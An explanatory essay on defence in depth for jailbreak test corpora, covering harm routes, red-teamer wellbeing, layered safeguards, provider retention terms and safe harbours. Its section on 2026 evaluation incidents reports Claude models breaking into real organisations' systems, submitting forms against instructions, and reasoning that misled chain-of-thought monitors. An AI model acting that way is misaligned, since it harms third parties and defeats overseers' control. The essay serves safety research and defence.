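# Defence in depth for adversarial safety corpora: gating external calls, withholding raw prompts and bounding claims

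## What an adversarial safety corpus contains and whom it can harm

An adversarial safety corpus is a collection of prompts, often with model responses and labels, that researchers build to test whether a language model's safeguards hold under attack. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, and many also filter the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model produce what these safeguards would normally block. Testers write jailbreaks to find weak points before other people do, a practice called red-teaming.

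To test a model's safeguards, the tester starts with a seed prompt, which is a plain harmful request, and applies an attack, which is a change that might get the request past the safeguards. The tester sends the resulting attack prompt to the target model, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a second language model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a response the judge counts as harmful, so 30 harmful responses in 200 attempts give a rate of 15%.

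Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, which introduced an open corpus of that name, wrote the attacker's task as a search. Find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where G is the harmful goal that the seed prompt states, LLM(P) is the target model's response to P, and P may be any string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Success here is whatever the judge counts as success, and judges err. The formula also has no people in it: no annotator, no company that runs the model, nobody against whom a criminal might use the output. To find the harm one has to look at what the test leaves behind.

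### One record, field by field

For each attempt, Chao and colleagues record the goal, a category, the attack prompt, the response, several query and token counts, and a yes-or-no label. The invented record below roughly follows that pattern, with placeholders for the harmful text.

| Field | Contents | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | [HARMFUL REQUEST: FRAUD] | Upsets some readers; seldom teaches anyone anything |
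| Attack prompt | [ATTACK TEXT CARRYING THE REQUEST] | Works for anyone who pastes it into a model with the same weakness |
| Response | [MODEL OUTPUT, 600 WORDS] | May contain instructions that work without any model |
| Label | Harmful | Picks out the attacks that work; distorts the success rate if it is wrong |
| Metadata | Model A; 12 queries; annotator 7; reasons for the rating | Shows which attack works where, and at what cost; may expose the annotator |

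The last two rows can cause harm, but people tend to be relaxed about them because they look like bookkeeping. Correct labels spare an attacker much of the work of testing the prompts. The metadata can also contain private information. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 people probed chatbots for a prejudice they had experienced themselves. Their worksheets put each tester's reasons for a rating next to the whole conversation, and some testers drew on incidents from their own lives. The researchers rightly de-identified the data on collection, but removing names does not remove these personal accounts.

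The responses in an adversarial safety corpus are often more dangerous than the attack prompts. A seed prompt only states what the attacker wants, and anybody can write one. An attack prompt is useful only while some accessible model has the weakness it exploits, and a developer who learns of the weakness can fix it. If a response sets out a correct procedure, a reader can use it without a model, and fixing the model later doesn't remove the text.

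Many responses that a judge counts as harmful are vague, wrong, or no more useful than what a library holds. An attack that works on many seed prompts is worth more to an attacker than any single response, because it can produce any number of them. A team cannot tell which responses are dangerous until somebody competent has read them, so a cautious team restricts every response first and sorts them afterwards.

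### Four routes to harm

Harm can reach people from such a record through reading, publication, transmission or a mistaken conclusion.

The most immediate harm comes from reading the corpus. Annotators have to read the responses they rate, and engineers sometimes have to read them when they open a file to find out why the code crashed.

Publishing raw prompts (the exact text, which a reader can paste into a model) in an appendix or downloadable dataset makes them available to people who want to misuse them. It also repeats any insults in the text to the groups they target. Researchers therefore withhold raw prompts and report their findings in other ways.

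Transmission is easier to overlook because it can happen without anyone intending to share anything. When a team tests a model that another company hosts, the corpus text goes to that company's computers. The same happens if the target model runs on the team's own machine but the judge does not. The software that Chao and colleagues supply can query both local and cloud models, so changing a setting may be enough to turn a private test into an external call. An external call is any transfer of corpus text or model output to a service outside the team's control. A gate is a control that blocks such calls unless stated conditions hold.

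A mistaken conclusion can do harm even if no harmful text is released. Someone who believes a wrong number may release a model or pay for the wrong repair because of it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers nearly reported such a number. They tested two content guards, classifiers that read a prompt and label it safe or unsafe, on 19 kinds of disguised prompt. They wanted to know whether a guard that let a disguised prompt through had failed to register the harmful content, or had registered it and passed the prompt anyway. More safety training of the guard's verdicts can help only in the second case. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to the guards' internal activity.

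The probe's readings passed an ordinary significance test for 17 of the 19 disguises on one guard and 12 on the other. On that evidence, the paper would have reported that both guards recognised most of the disguised material and let it through. But the harmful prompts were longer than the harmless ones, about 86 characters against 74, and the probe could separate the two by length alone. Controlling for length left six disguises on the first guard and seven on the second, and further checks left three and four. A difference in prompt length had nearly been reported as a finding about security products, and buyers of those products could not have detected the error. The remedy is a bounded claim, a result stated with its uncertainty and the system, attacks, judge and sample to which it applies.

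Closing one of these routes does little to close the others. For example, a team that never publishes a prompt may still send every prompt to an outside judge.

### The framework of 2022, and what language models added

Before jailbreaks appeared, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had long collected hate speech and misinformation to build detectors for them. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) compared this work to that of a chemistry laboratory, which has protocols for poisonous gases, and set out to write the missing protocol for harmful text.

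"Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research" sorts harms on three axes. The first is the type of harm, such as misinformation, hate speech or stereotypes. The second is whether the researcher sought the harmful content or came across it while doing something else. Harmful content is more concentrated when it is sought, but people can prepare for it. The third is who is harmed: the people represented in the data, those who work with it, or those who read the research.

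For the people at work, Kirk and colleagues recommend a realistic briefing before the project starts, regular check-ins, less exposure, psychological support and a debriefing at the end. For publication they propose a documentation standard called HARMCHECK. An author fills in short statements under five headings:

- **Risk of harm protocol**: what the risks were, to whom, and what the team did about them.
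- **Preview**: where the content warnings stand, which should be at least a page before the first example.
- **Distance**: how the layout separates harmful examples from the author's own words.
- **Disclaim**: where the text came from and, for false claims, what the truth is. This heading is optional.
- **Respect**: what the author did to protect the dignity and privacy of the people in the data.

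The framework was meant to start a conversation, and it comes with a warning against treating it as a compliance form. Most of it applies to jailbreak research without change. Its stated scope excludes harms that models trained on such data go on to cause.

The framework does not fully fit language-model testing, partly because a jailbreak, unlike a hateful post, is a set of instructions to software. It may act on any model that reads it, including one used only to summarise or grade it. Chao and colleagues had a related but harmless problem when choosing a model as a judge. One candidate often refused to rate the material, and a larger one did so only after they rewrote its instructions. A judge that followed instructions in the material would be a worse problem, because it could return a false label without any visible error.

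The other difficulty is where the text comes from. A researcher who collects hate speech can at least say that it already existed, whereas a successful jailbreak test produces new text. Researchers using HARMCHECK report the origin of a harmful example, and for a jailbroken response the origin is the experiment. The team that ran it is therefore responsible for creating the text as well as keeping it, a case that the axis from sought to unsought does not cover. The 2022 risk groups also have no obvious place for a company that receives a harmful prompt through an external call, or for the victim of someone who follows a model's instructions.

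### What the work does to the people who do it

The 2022 advice on harm to handlers had little direct evidence behind it, at least for red-teaming. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) still found little empirical research on the subject and relied on a comparison with content moderation, the job of reviewing flagged posts and pictures for an online platform.

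The comparison holds only up to a point, because moderators review what others have made, whereas a red-teamer has to imagine the harm, play the part of someone who wants it, get the model to produce it and then document the result. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that taking part in a harm, even a simulated one, hurts in ways that watching does not. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a learner they knew to be a computer character. The volunteers still showed physical signs of stress, though milder ones when the learner existed only as text. Pendse and colleagues also collect red-teamers' reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. In contrast, red-teamers in a study by the AI developer Anthropic felt positive about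 the task.

Kim and colleagues measured the effects of adversarial testing on 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group many Koreans look down on. For 45 minutes, the testers tried to make chatbots express that contempt. Their self-rated distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by the usual convention, and their negative mood rose by about as much. Their regard for their own group fell, but their regard for themselves as individuals showed no significant change. Five testers reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

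All this happened despite careful protection. The team had screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and excluded seven, researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants had a rest and a debriefing afterwards. Nobody reported lasting distress. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and many described a sense of agency in guarding others from the same treatment. The study was small, had no comparison group, and involved people attacking a prejudice against themselves, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to a security engineer who spends a week on fraud prompts.

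For longer exposure, the best figures still come from moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave clinical questionnaires to 166 moderators working for international contractors and to 19 in the United States. About 26% of each group scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 48.5% and 42.1% respectively scored above the cut-off for depression. Rates were lower in diagnostic interviews with the American group, where one moderator in 19 met the criteria for current post-traumatic stress disorder. Three had a current mood disorder, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technical-support workers. Nobody had tested the moderators before they took the job, so the study cannot show that the job made them ill.

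Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between moderators' hours of exposure to distressing material and their symptoms, but this does not justify longer shifts. Most moderators in the study spent about four hours a day or less on such material, probably because their employers capped it, and a real effect of longer exposure could easily go undetected within so narrow a range. The researchers did find an association between poor workplace culture and worse depression.

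Culture and employment status matter even more because much of this work falls to people with few protections. Crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through online platforms, seldom have a personnel department or employer-funded counselling, and *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) adds that they often get little or no warning of what a task contains. The review of earlier research in *Locating Risk* (2025) suggests that the burden on each person is growing, because software is taking over routine labelling and leaving the disturbing and difficult items to humans. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study with 17 people who do or study red-teaming in firms and universities, found that the work fell disproportionately on marginalised groups, particularly where support was lacking.

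Pendse and colleagues adapt protections for red-teamers from other professions. Actors use routines called de-roling to step out of a part, and afterwards discuss how it felt to play it. Similarly, a red-teamer could keep a separate account or chat program for attacks and close it at the end of the session. Social workers do better with a varied caseload, so managers should vary red-teamers' assignments. Newsrooms have appointed staff who can recognise distress among their reporters. Paid peer supporters and counselling kept private from the employer come from content moderation.

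These proposals are sensible, but they rest on analogy, and Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers. The evidence they cite from moderators is mixed. Talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were associated with lower distress, but using the services was not. People in distress are presumably the most likely to use the services, so this is only weak evidence that the services don't help. Kim and colleagues used several protections at once and did not compare them with anything, so it is unclear how much any of them helped.

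The simplest measure is to limit how many people see the data and how much of it they see. Kirk and colleagues suggest using dummy text to build and debug the software, and bringing in the real data only when the experiment requires it. An engineer checking that the success rate is calculated correctly needs the label column, not the responses.

### Hard cases

What makes a collection an adversarial safety corpus is its purpose, and this has some odd-looking results at the edges.

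An adversarial safety corpus should include benign prompts, because a model that refuses everything near a topic is not distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one request asks for help with a charity fraud, and its benign counterpart asks about firms that committed one. Leaving out the benign prompts can harm decision-makers by hiding how often a guard blocks harmless requests. The guards that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked 45 and 23 of the 100 benign prompts before any disguise was applied, which a count of blocked attacks alone would not have shown. Most benign prompts can circulate freely, but some need a second look, since Chao and colleagues concede that a fraction are borderline and that model providers might disagree about them.

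A jailbreak template is an attack prompt with an empty slot in place of the seed prompt. It may contain nothing that would disturb an annotator or trigger a filter for offensive words, but it is the reusable part of the attack. Kirk and colleagues recommend replacing slurs with placeholders in published examples. This works well for hate speech, where the slur causes the harm, but replacing the seed prompt in a jailbreak with a placeholder produces a template that readers can use with any request. A template therefore counts as a raw prompt for publication and transmission, even if it contains no offensive text.

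Some sets contain only refusals. These responses are usually harmless to read, although a refusal can restate the request, and some include a partial answer. Any prompts still in the file need the same care as before, because another model may accept what this one refused. Discarding everything except the refusals produces an attack success rate of zero, whatever the model did, so no rate computed from such a set is meaningful. The set is still fine for testing code or training a new annotator.

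## When several safeguards are stronger than one

Even if a team forbids its engineers to send the corpus to outside services, one of them will eventually do it by accident. Defence in depth means planning for that mistake by arranging several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. The engineer's error then exposes nothing unless the gate on external calls also fails to block the call and the file contains raw prompts.

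Defence in depth differs from redundancy, which means keeping copies of one safeguard. If a team runs the same filter on two machines, one copy can take over when the other crashes, but a prompt that gets past one will also get past the other because both have the same blind spots.

Secrecy, by contrast, relies on outsiders not knowing something, such as the web address of an unprotected folder. This may slow an intruder, but anyone who finds the address can open the folder. Withholding raw prompts from a paper can look similar, but it keeps back the harmful text itself, while hiding an address only conceals the folder's lack of protection.

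### Process, artifact and epistemic safeguards

Process safeguards govern who may do what, for example by requiring a second person to approve every external call. Artifact safeguards govern what the files contain, for example by putting placeholders where the raw prompts would be. Epistemic safeguards govern what anyone may conclude, for example by requiring bounded claims or by forbidding anyone to call a machine isolated until somebody has tried to reach the internet from it.

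These safeguards tend to fail for different reasons. People who approve external calls get tired or hurried. The script that removes raw prompts from a file may miss a column. A rule limiting what can be concluded fails when everyone on the team takes the conclusion for granted. Combining the three kinds of safeguard is therefore probably more effective than adding more of one kind.

A safeguard on one route to harm does little to block the others, so a team has to count its safeguards separately for each route. Gating external calls, withholding raw prompts and bounding claims therefore does not give a team three layers against every harm.

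### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose that three safeguards stand between a corpus and an accidental external call, and that each fails on 5% of the occasions when the team needs it. If the failures are independent, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

All three fail together 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 occasions. Now add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, which is one fault or false assumption that disables several safeguards at once. In the other 99% of cases the three safeguards fail independently, as before:

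0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

The risk is now about 1.01%, some 80 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. The same calculation for other numbers of safeguards gives this:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 1.00% |

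Two independent safeguards are about four times safer than any number of safeguards that share the fault. When safeguards share the fault, adding a fourth to the three reduces the risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while halving the chance of the fault roughly halves the risk. Independence therefore matters more than the number of layers, at least once there are two, though a second safeguard is still well worth adding.

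These failure rates are invented, and few teams could measure their own. Multiplying them also assumes that each run is independent of the last, but a wrong setting stays wrong until somebody corrects it. The figure of one in 8,000 is best read as what a team would get if its safeguards failed independently of one another, which is seldom the case.

Most of the connections between safeguards in a corpus project are mundane. One administrator's account may be able to switch off the gate, the log and the alert. One language model may both screen prompts before release and judge the responses, and so misread the same text twice. Or the team may wrongly believe that a file holds only placeholders, which disables three safeguards at once because nobody asks for approval, somebody adds the file to the gate's list of safe files, and nobody reads the log.

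### Anthropic's evaluation incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records for tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In four of those six runs, Claude accessed the same organisation's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

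All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find information hidden on another machine in a practice network. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection.

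Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

- validating every route to the internet before the tests began;
- monitoring the logs while the tests ran;
- reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which both companies could have done;
- telling Claude in the prompt that it did have internet access, which might have changed its behaviour.

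A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

The assumption that the environment was isolated also weakened other safeguards. Anthropic had run the models without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its public products, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic said this was safe only if the environment was contained. Claude still had its safety training, but it had also been given a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. This was a common-cause failure, because one false statement about the network undermined the reason for removing the classifiers and also made the safety training less effective.

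Anthropic's September assessment gives a further example, from tests of its newer monitors on the incidents. Monitors designed to read a model's written reasoning would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because they treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, although Anthropic built them after the incidents and was testing them on cases it already knew. A safeguard that relies on information from the model it guards is hardly independent of that model. A judge has the same weakness if it accepts a target model's claim that a harmful answer is only fiction.

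A more accurate prompt might not have helped much. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often if it saw clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, telling the model that its target was a real person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

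Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to avoid unverified claims about the environment. This is sensible, but models can disregard instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including some in which Claude submitted forms it should not have. In one of these, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the model had explicit instructions to stop before submitting. Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations.

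In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a set that its original search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which raised the July total to seven runs. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model in this case had tried eight times to abandon the exercise and could not, so a working exit might have stopped the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

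None of these numbers gives a failure rate. BTW Media rightly warns against dividing six by 141,006 (0.004%), because the runs differed in model, configuration and date. Four of the six were also repeats of one exercise and shared its flaw, so they were not independent failures.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The safeguard of limiting claims to what the evidence supports had failed in the report on the incidents as well as in the tests.

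Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. A report that METR published on 5 November concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR does not seem to have published any findings on the incidents by that date. Outside comment has been limited. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security researcher who was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

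### How much carries over to a corpus of prompts

Claude was acting as an agent in these tests and could issue commands, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. A corpus can't act on its own. Its prompts leave when a person or a script sends them, and the usual result is harmful text on another company's computers, which is bad but is not a break-in. The frequency and severity of Anthropic's incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a corpus leaks or how much damage a leak does. The comparison is closer if the target model can browse the web or use other tools during the test.

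People asserted isolation without verifying it, and that lesson does carry over. Corpus projects are full of similar assertions, such as a folder named "offline", a setting labelled "local judge", or a note that a file contains no raw prompts. Many of them take minutes to test. An engineer can search the file for a few known seed prompts, or disconnect the machine from the network and see whether the judge still answers a harmless question. After that, the engineer can monitor outgoing traffic. Anthropic now wants the isolation of its cyber evaluations verified before every evaluation, and a corpus team would do well to copy this, since a setting that was correct last month may have changed.

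### Complacency and cost

Defence in depth may make people careless, since a reviewer who knows that two colleagues will check the same file may look less closely. In a possible example from Anthropic's August account, reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. But by that spring problems were also arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them, so overload explains the mistakes at least as well as carelessness. People can also trust a single safeguard too much, as they evidently did before the July incidents, which happened under something close to one.

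Several independent safeguards can be more reliable than one careful safeguard, even when complacency weakens each of them. Suppose complacency quadruples every failure rate, from 5% to 20%. Three independent safeguards would then all fail 0.8% of the time, compared with 5% for one careful safeguard. Each of the three would have to fail about 37% of the time before the single safeguard did as well. But careless people often relax for the same reason, such as believing that the machine is offline. The failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying their rates gives the wrong answer. A team can check for this by planting a harmless dummy record that a particular safeguard should catch, and seeing whether it does so without help from the others.

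The objection about cost is harder to answer. From April, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. A university group of four cannot do this. Even specialists make mistakes. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it spent more on security afterwards.

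Small teams also find independence harder to achieve. If the same person approves external calls, maintains the gate and reads the logs, three process safeguards amount to little more than one. Such a team should put more of its effort into artifact safeguards, above all into deleting responses it does not need, because a deleted response cannot leak if that person later makes a mistake. In the table, the second safeguard provides most of the added protection, so two safeguards of different kinds, both tested, are a reasonable minimum for a group with no security staff. A group that cannot manage two should probably leave the most dangerous material alone, even though some weaknesses will then go unfound.

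## When a harmful prompt may be sent to another company's model

Suppose a team has 200 prompts ready to test how often a commercial model will help with fraud. To run the test, it has to send some of them to the company that runs the model, so it needs a rule for when to allow external calls. An authorised transmission is an external call that the law allows, the provider permits, and the team needs to answer its research question.

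People tend to check one of these conditions and assume the others are met. Asking a chatbot for a phishing email is probably lawful in most places if nobody means to send it, but it may still break the provider's rules. A provider's permission does not make a crime lawful, and a provider may welcome a test that the team could have run just as well on its own machine. Teams are most likely to skip checking whether they need to send the prompt out, since nobody outside the team will enforce that condition.

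### What a provider does with the text

A provider runs the prompt through its model, usually checks it for misuse with classifiers, and keeps a copy for a while. The table gives OpenAI's terms as of early November 2026, taken from its page about data sent through its API, the connection that lets a customer's software query a hosted model. Anthropic's ordinary terms come from its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, which has no date. The terms for its most capable models come from *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and took effect on 9 June 2026.

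| Service | Normal storage | Exceptions | Training on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store text until the customer deletes it | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text, 7 years for classifier scores, 5 years for feedback | No |
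| Anthropic API, covered models | 30 days, on every platform | Longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it | No |

For jailbreak testers, the exceptions matter more than the 30-day rule. Most customers will seldom trigger the two-year rule, but a corpus of harmful prompts is what the classifiers are designed to flag. A team that tests Anthropic's models should therefore expect the company to keep the text for two years. The feedback rule is also easy to trigger by accident. If an engineer attaches a harmful response to a bug report, Anthropic will probably store it for five years.

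With OpenAI, storage also depends on which feature the team uses. A text prompt sent through the basic chat feature normally leaves a copy only in the abuse-monitoring log. If the team uploads the corpus as a file, submits it as a batch job or loads it into OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool, which a tester would naturally choose, OpenAI keeps it until somebody deletes it.

Both companies offer some customers zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their text. However, OpenAI can withdraw it from a particular customer for a particular model to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. The provider also still receives and processes every prompt, so sending one is an external call even if nothing is stored.

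Data retention terms can change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic ruled out zero data retention for its covered models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers objected, and that by the start of September the company had restored it for eligible users of Claude Fable 5.1. A later system is meant to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. A team should therefore record when it checked the terms and check them again before each round of tests.

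Training on the prompts would spoil the test. A model trained on the 200 fraud prompts may refuse all of them but still answer a new one, which would lower the attack success rate without making the model much safer. OpenAI does not train on API data by default, and Anthropic's commercial terms rule it out. A leak is more likely if a tester tries a few prompts in a personal chat account. Anthropic can train on those chats if the account's model-improvement setting is on, and switching it off later does not remove the text from models already trained on it.

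Even without training on the prompts, a provider that reads them can fix the weaknesses they reveal. This helps its users, but rerunning the test then measures a different system.

### Suspended accounts and safe harbours

A provider can also close the account, which may end several projects if a research group depends on it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended the accounts of researchers working in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had reported that its image generator plagiarised pictures. Such suspensions reportedly cost hundreds of dollars.

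At the time, all four companies, along with Google and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking in their terms of service. They could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, or take the researcher to court. OpenAI often did not enforce its rules. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and with their colleagues, withheld most details to protect the people concerned, and admitted that they had not heard from anyone who had been too worried to start. Their account establishes that the four companies suspended researchers' accounts, but not how often.

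The fear of suspension may have done more damage than the suspensions themselves. Longpre and colleagues thought it pushed researchers towards milder topics, which would leave the most dangerous weaknesses to people who don't care about losing their accounts. They asked companies to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise their accounts, with an appeal if it happens anyway. Researchers need both because a suspended account can stop their work even if the company has promised not to sue.

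OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, but progress elsewhere was slow. In its policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) makes the same case for safe harbours. It found that none of seven leading developers gave outside research comprehensive protection.

The main change since then came on 20 January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for companies that invite outsiders to find flaws, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else sues. It covers attempts to bypass safety measures, which earlier safe harbours often left out. HackerOne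 also wants the company and the researcher to agree on what counts as good faith, a decision that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves in 2024.

The protection applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it does not add any system to the list that outsiders may test. If a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, the bank has promised not to sue over tests of the chatbot, but the prompts go to OpenAI, which has made no such promise. The published commitments also contain no clear equivalent of the technical safe harbour, so an adopter might still suspend a tester's account.

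HackerOne named no adopters of the safe harbour in its announcement. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and others as customers, and readers could easily mistake them for adopters. HackerOne sells the programmes the safe harbour covers, so its praise is partly advertising. Companies that adopt the safe harbour have a badge on their programme page, and a tester should check for it and save a dated copy of the page before sending anything.

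### Programmes for approved testers

Some providers select outsiders to test their models. OpenAI has a network of red-teamers, which CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes as closely managed. OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who gets it, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. In March, OpenAI opened a public bug bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

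Other programmes control who may use a model at all. According to Willing, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it has vetted through its trusted-access programmes, because of what the model can do in cybersecurity and biology. Being approved to use a model doesn't give a team permission to attack it, so a team inside such a programme should get its tests approved in writing. It should also ask whether approved users get the same safeguards as everyone else. If they don't, the results won't apply to the version the public uses.

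The obvious weakness of these programmes is that the company under test picks the testers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants, and reported that some applicants never heard back. They suggested letting universities or non-profit bodies choose instead, and noted that the University of Michigan already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. A team with an independent question should probably apply anyway, but also design a version of the study it can run if nobody answers.

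### What a provider cannot permit

A company that waives its right to sue testers can't exempt them from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content is a crime in some jurisdictions, even for red-teaming, and that the risk is greatest with images and video. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

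Sexual images of children are the clearest case. In the UK, making such an image is an offence with only narrow exceptions, and generating one with a model counts as making it, so a researcher whose test succeeds has committed the act the law forbids. Testing only with text may still be illegal in Canada, where the Criminal Code also covers some written material. Uploading an existing image to see how a model reacts does not avoid the problem either. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child abuse and keeps suspected ones for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention.

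This leaves a gap in testing, since developers cannot directly check whether their own models will produce the material. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests under set conditions. Anyone who wants to rely on such a scheme has to confirm that it is in force and that the authorisation covers them by name. An ordinary research team should leave the category out of its corpus and say so when it reports an attack success rate.

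For some other material, the purpose does matter. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but accepts academic research as a reasonable excuse. A researcher would still have to raise that defence after being accused, and it applies only in the UK. A team that tests prompts about weapons or terrorism therefore needs legal advice before the first external call.

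### Commercial services or models on one's own machines

Whether a team needs to send its prompts out depends on what it wants to conclude, as two studies from 2026 illustrate.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) reports attacks on three commercial models through their providers' APIs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. A model trained to write attacks held one conversation of up to ten rounds with each target for each of five harmful goals. Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak.

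The same three commercial models also judged the responses. About 112 attack prompts reached a target, and every response went to all three judges, together with the harmful goal. Judging therefore took about 336 calls, three quarters of all the external calls to commercial models in the experiment. About 224 of the judging calls sent text produced by one company's model to a different company.

The calls to the targets were necessary because the study was about those products. The judging calls are harder to defend as a general practice. Owiredu-Ashley wanted to measure how far these particular judges agreed with one another, which is a reason to use them. A team that only wants labels could avoid most of the exposure by running a judge on its own hardware, provided it checks the judge's accuracy.

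The other study, from August, is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026). The researchers used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They compared the models' internal states on harmful requests and matched harmless ones, then edited those states just before the model began its answer. Ordinary commercial APIs do not allow this, so the researchers had to run the models on machines they could control.

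When an attack worked, the models still distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one while reading it, but the difference had weakened by the point where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes restored the refusal. Zhang and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern in content guards. Chowdhury and colleagues went further by changing the internal states and observing the effect, which gives much better evidence of a cause than a correlation does.

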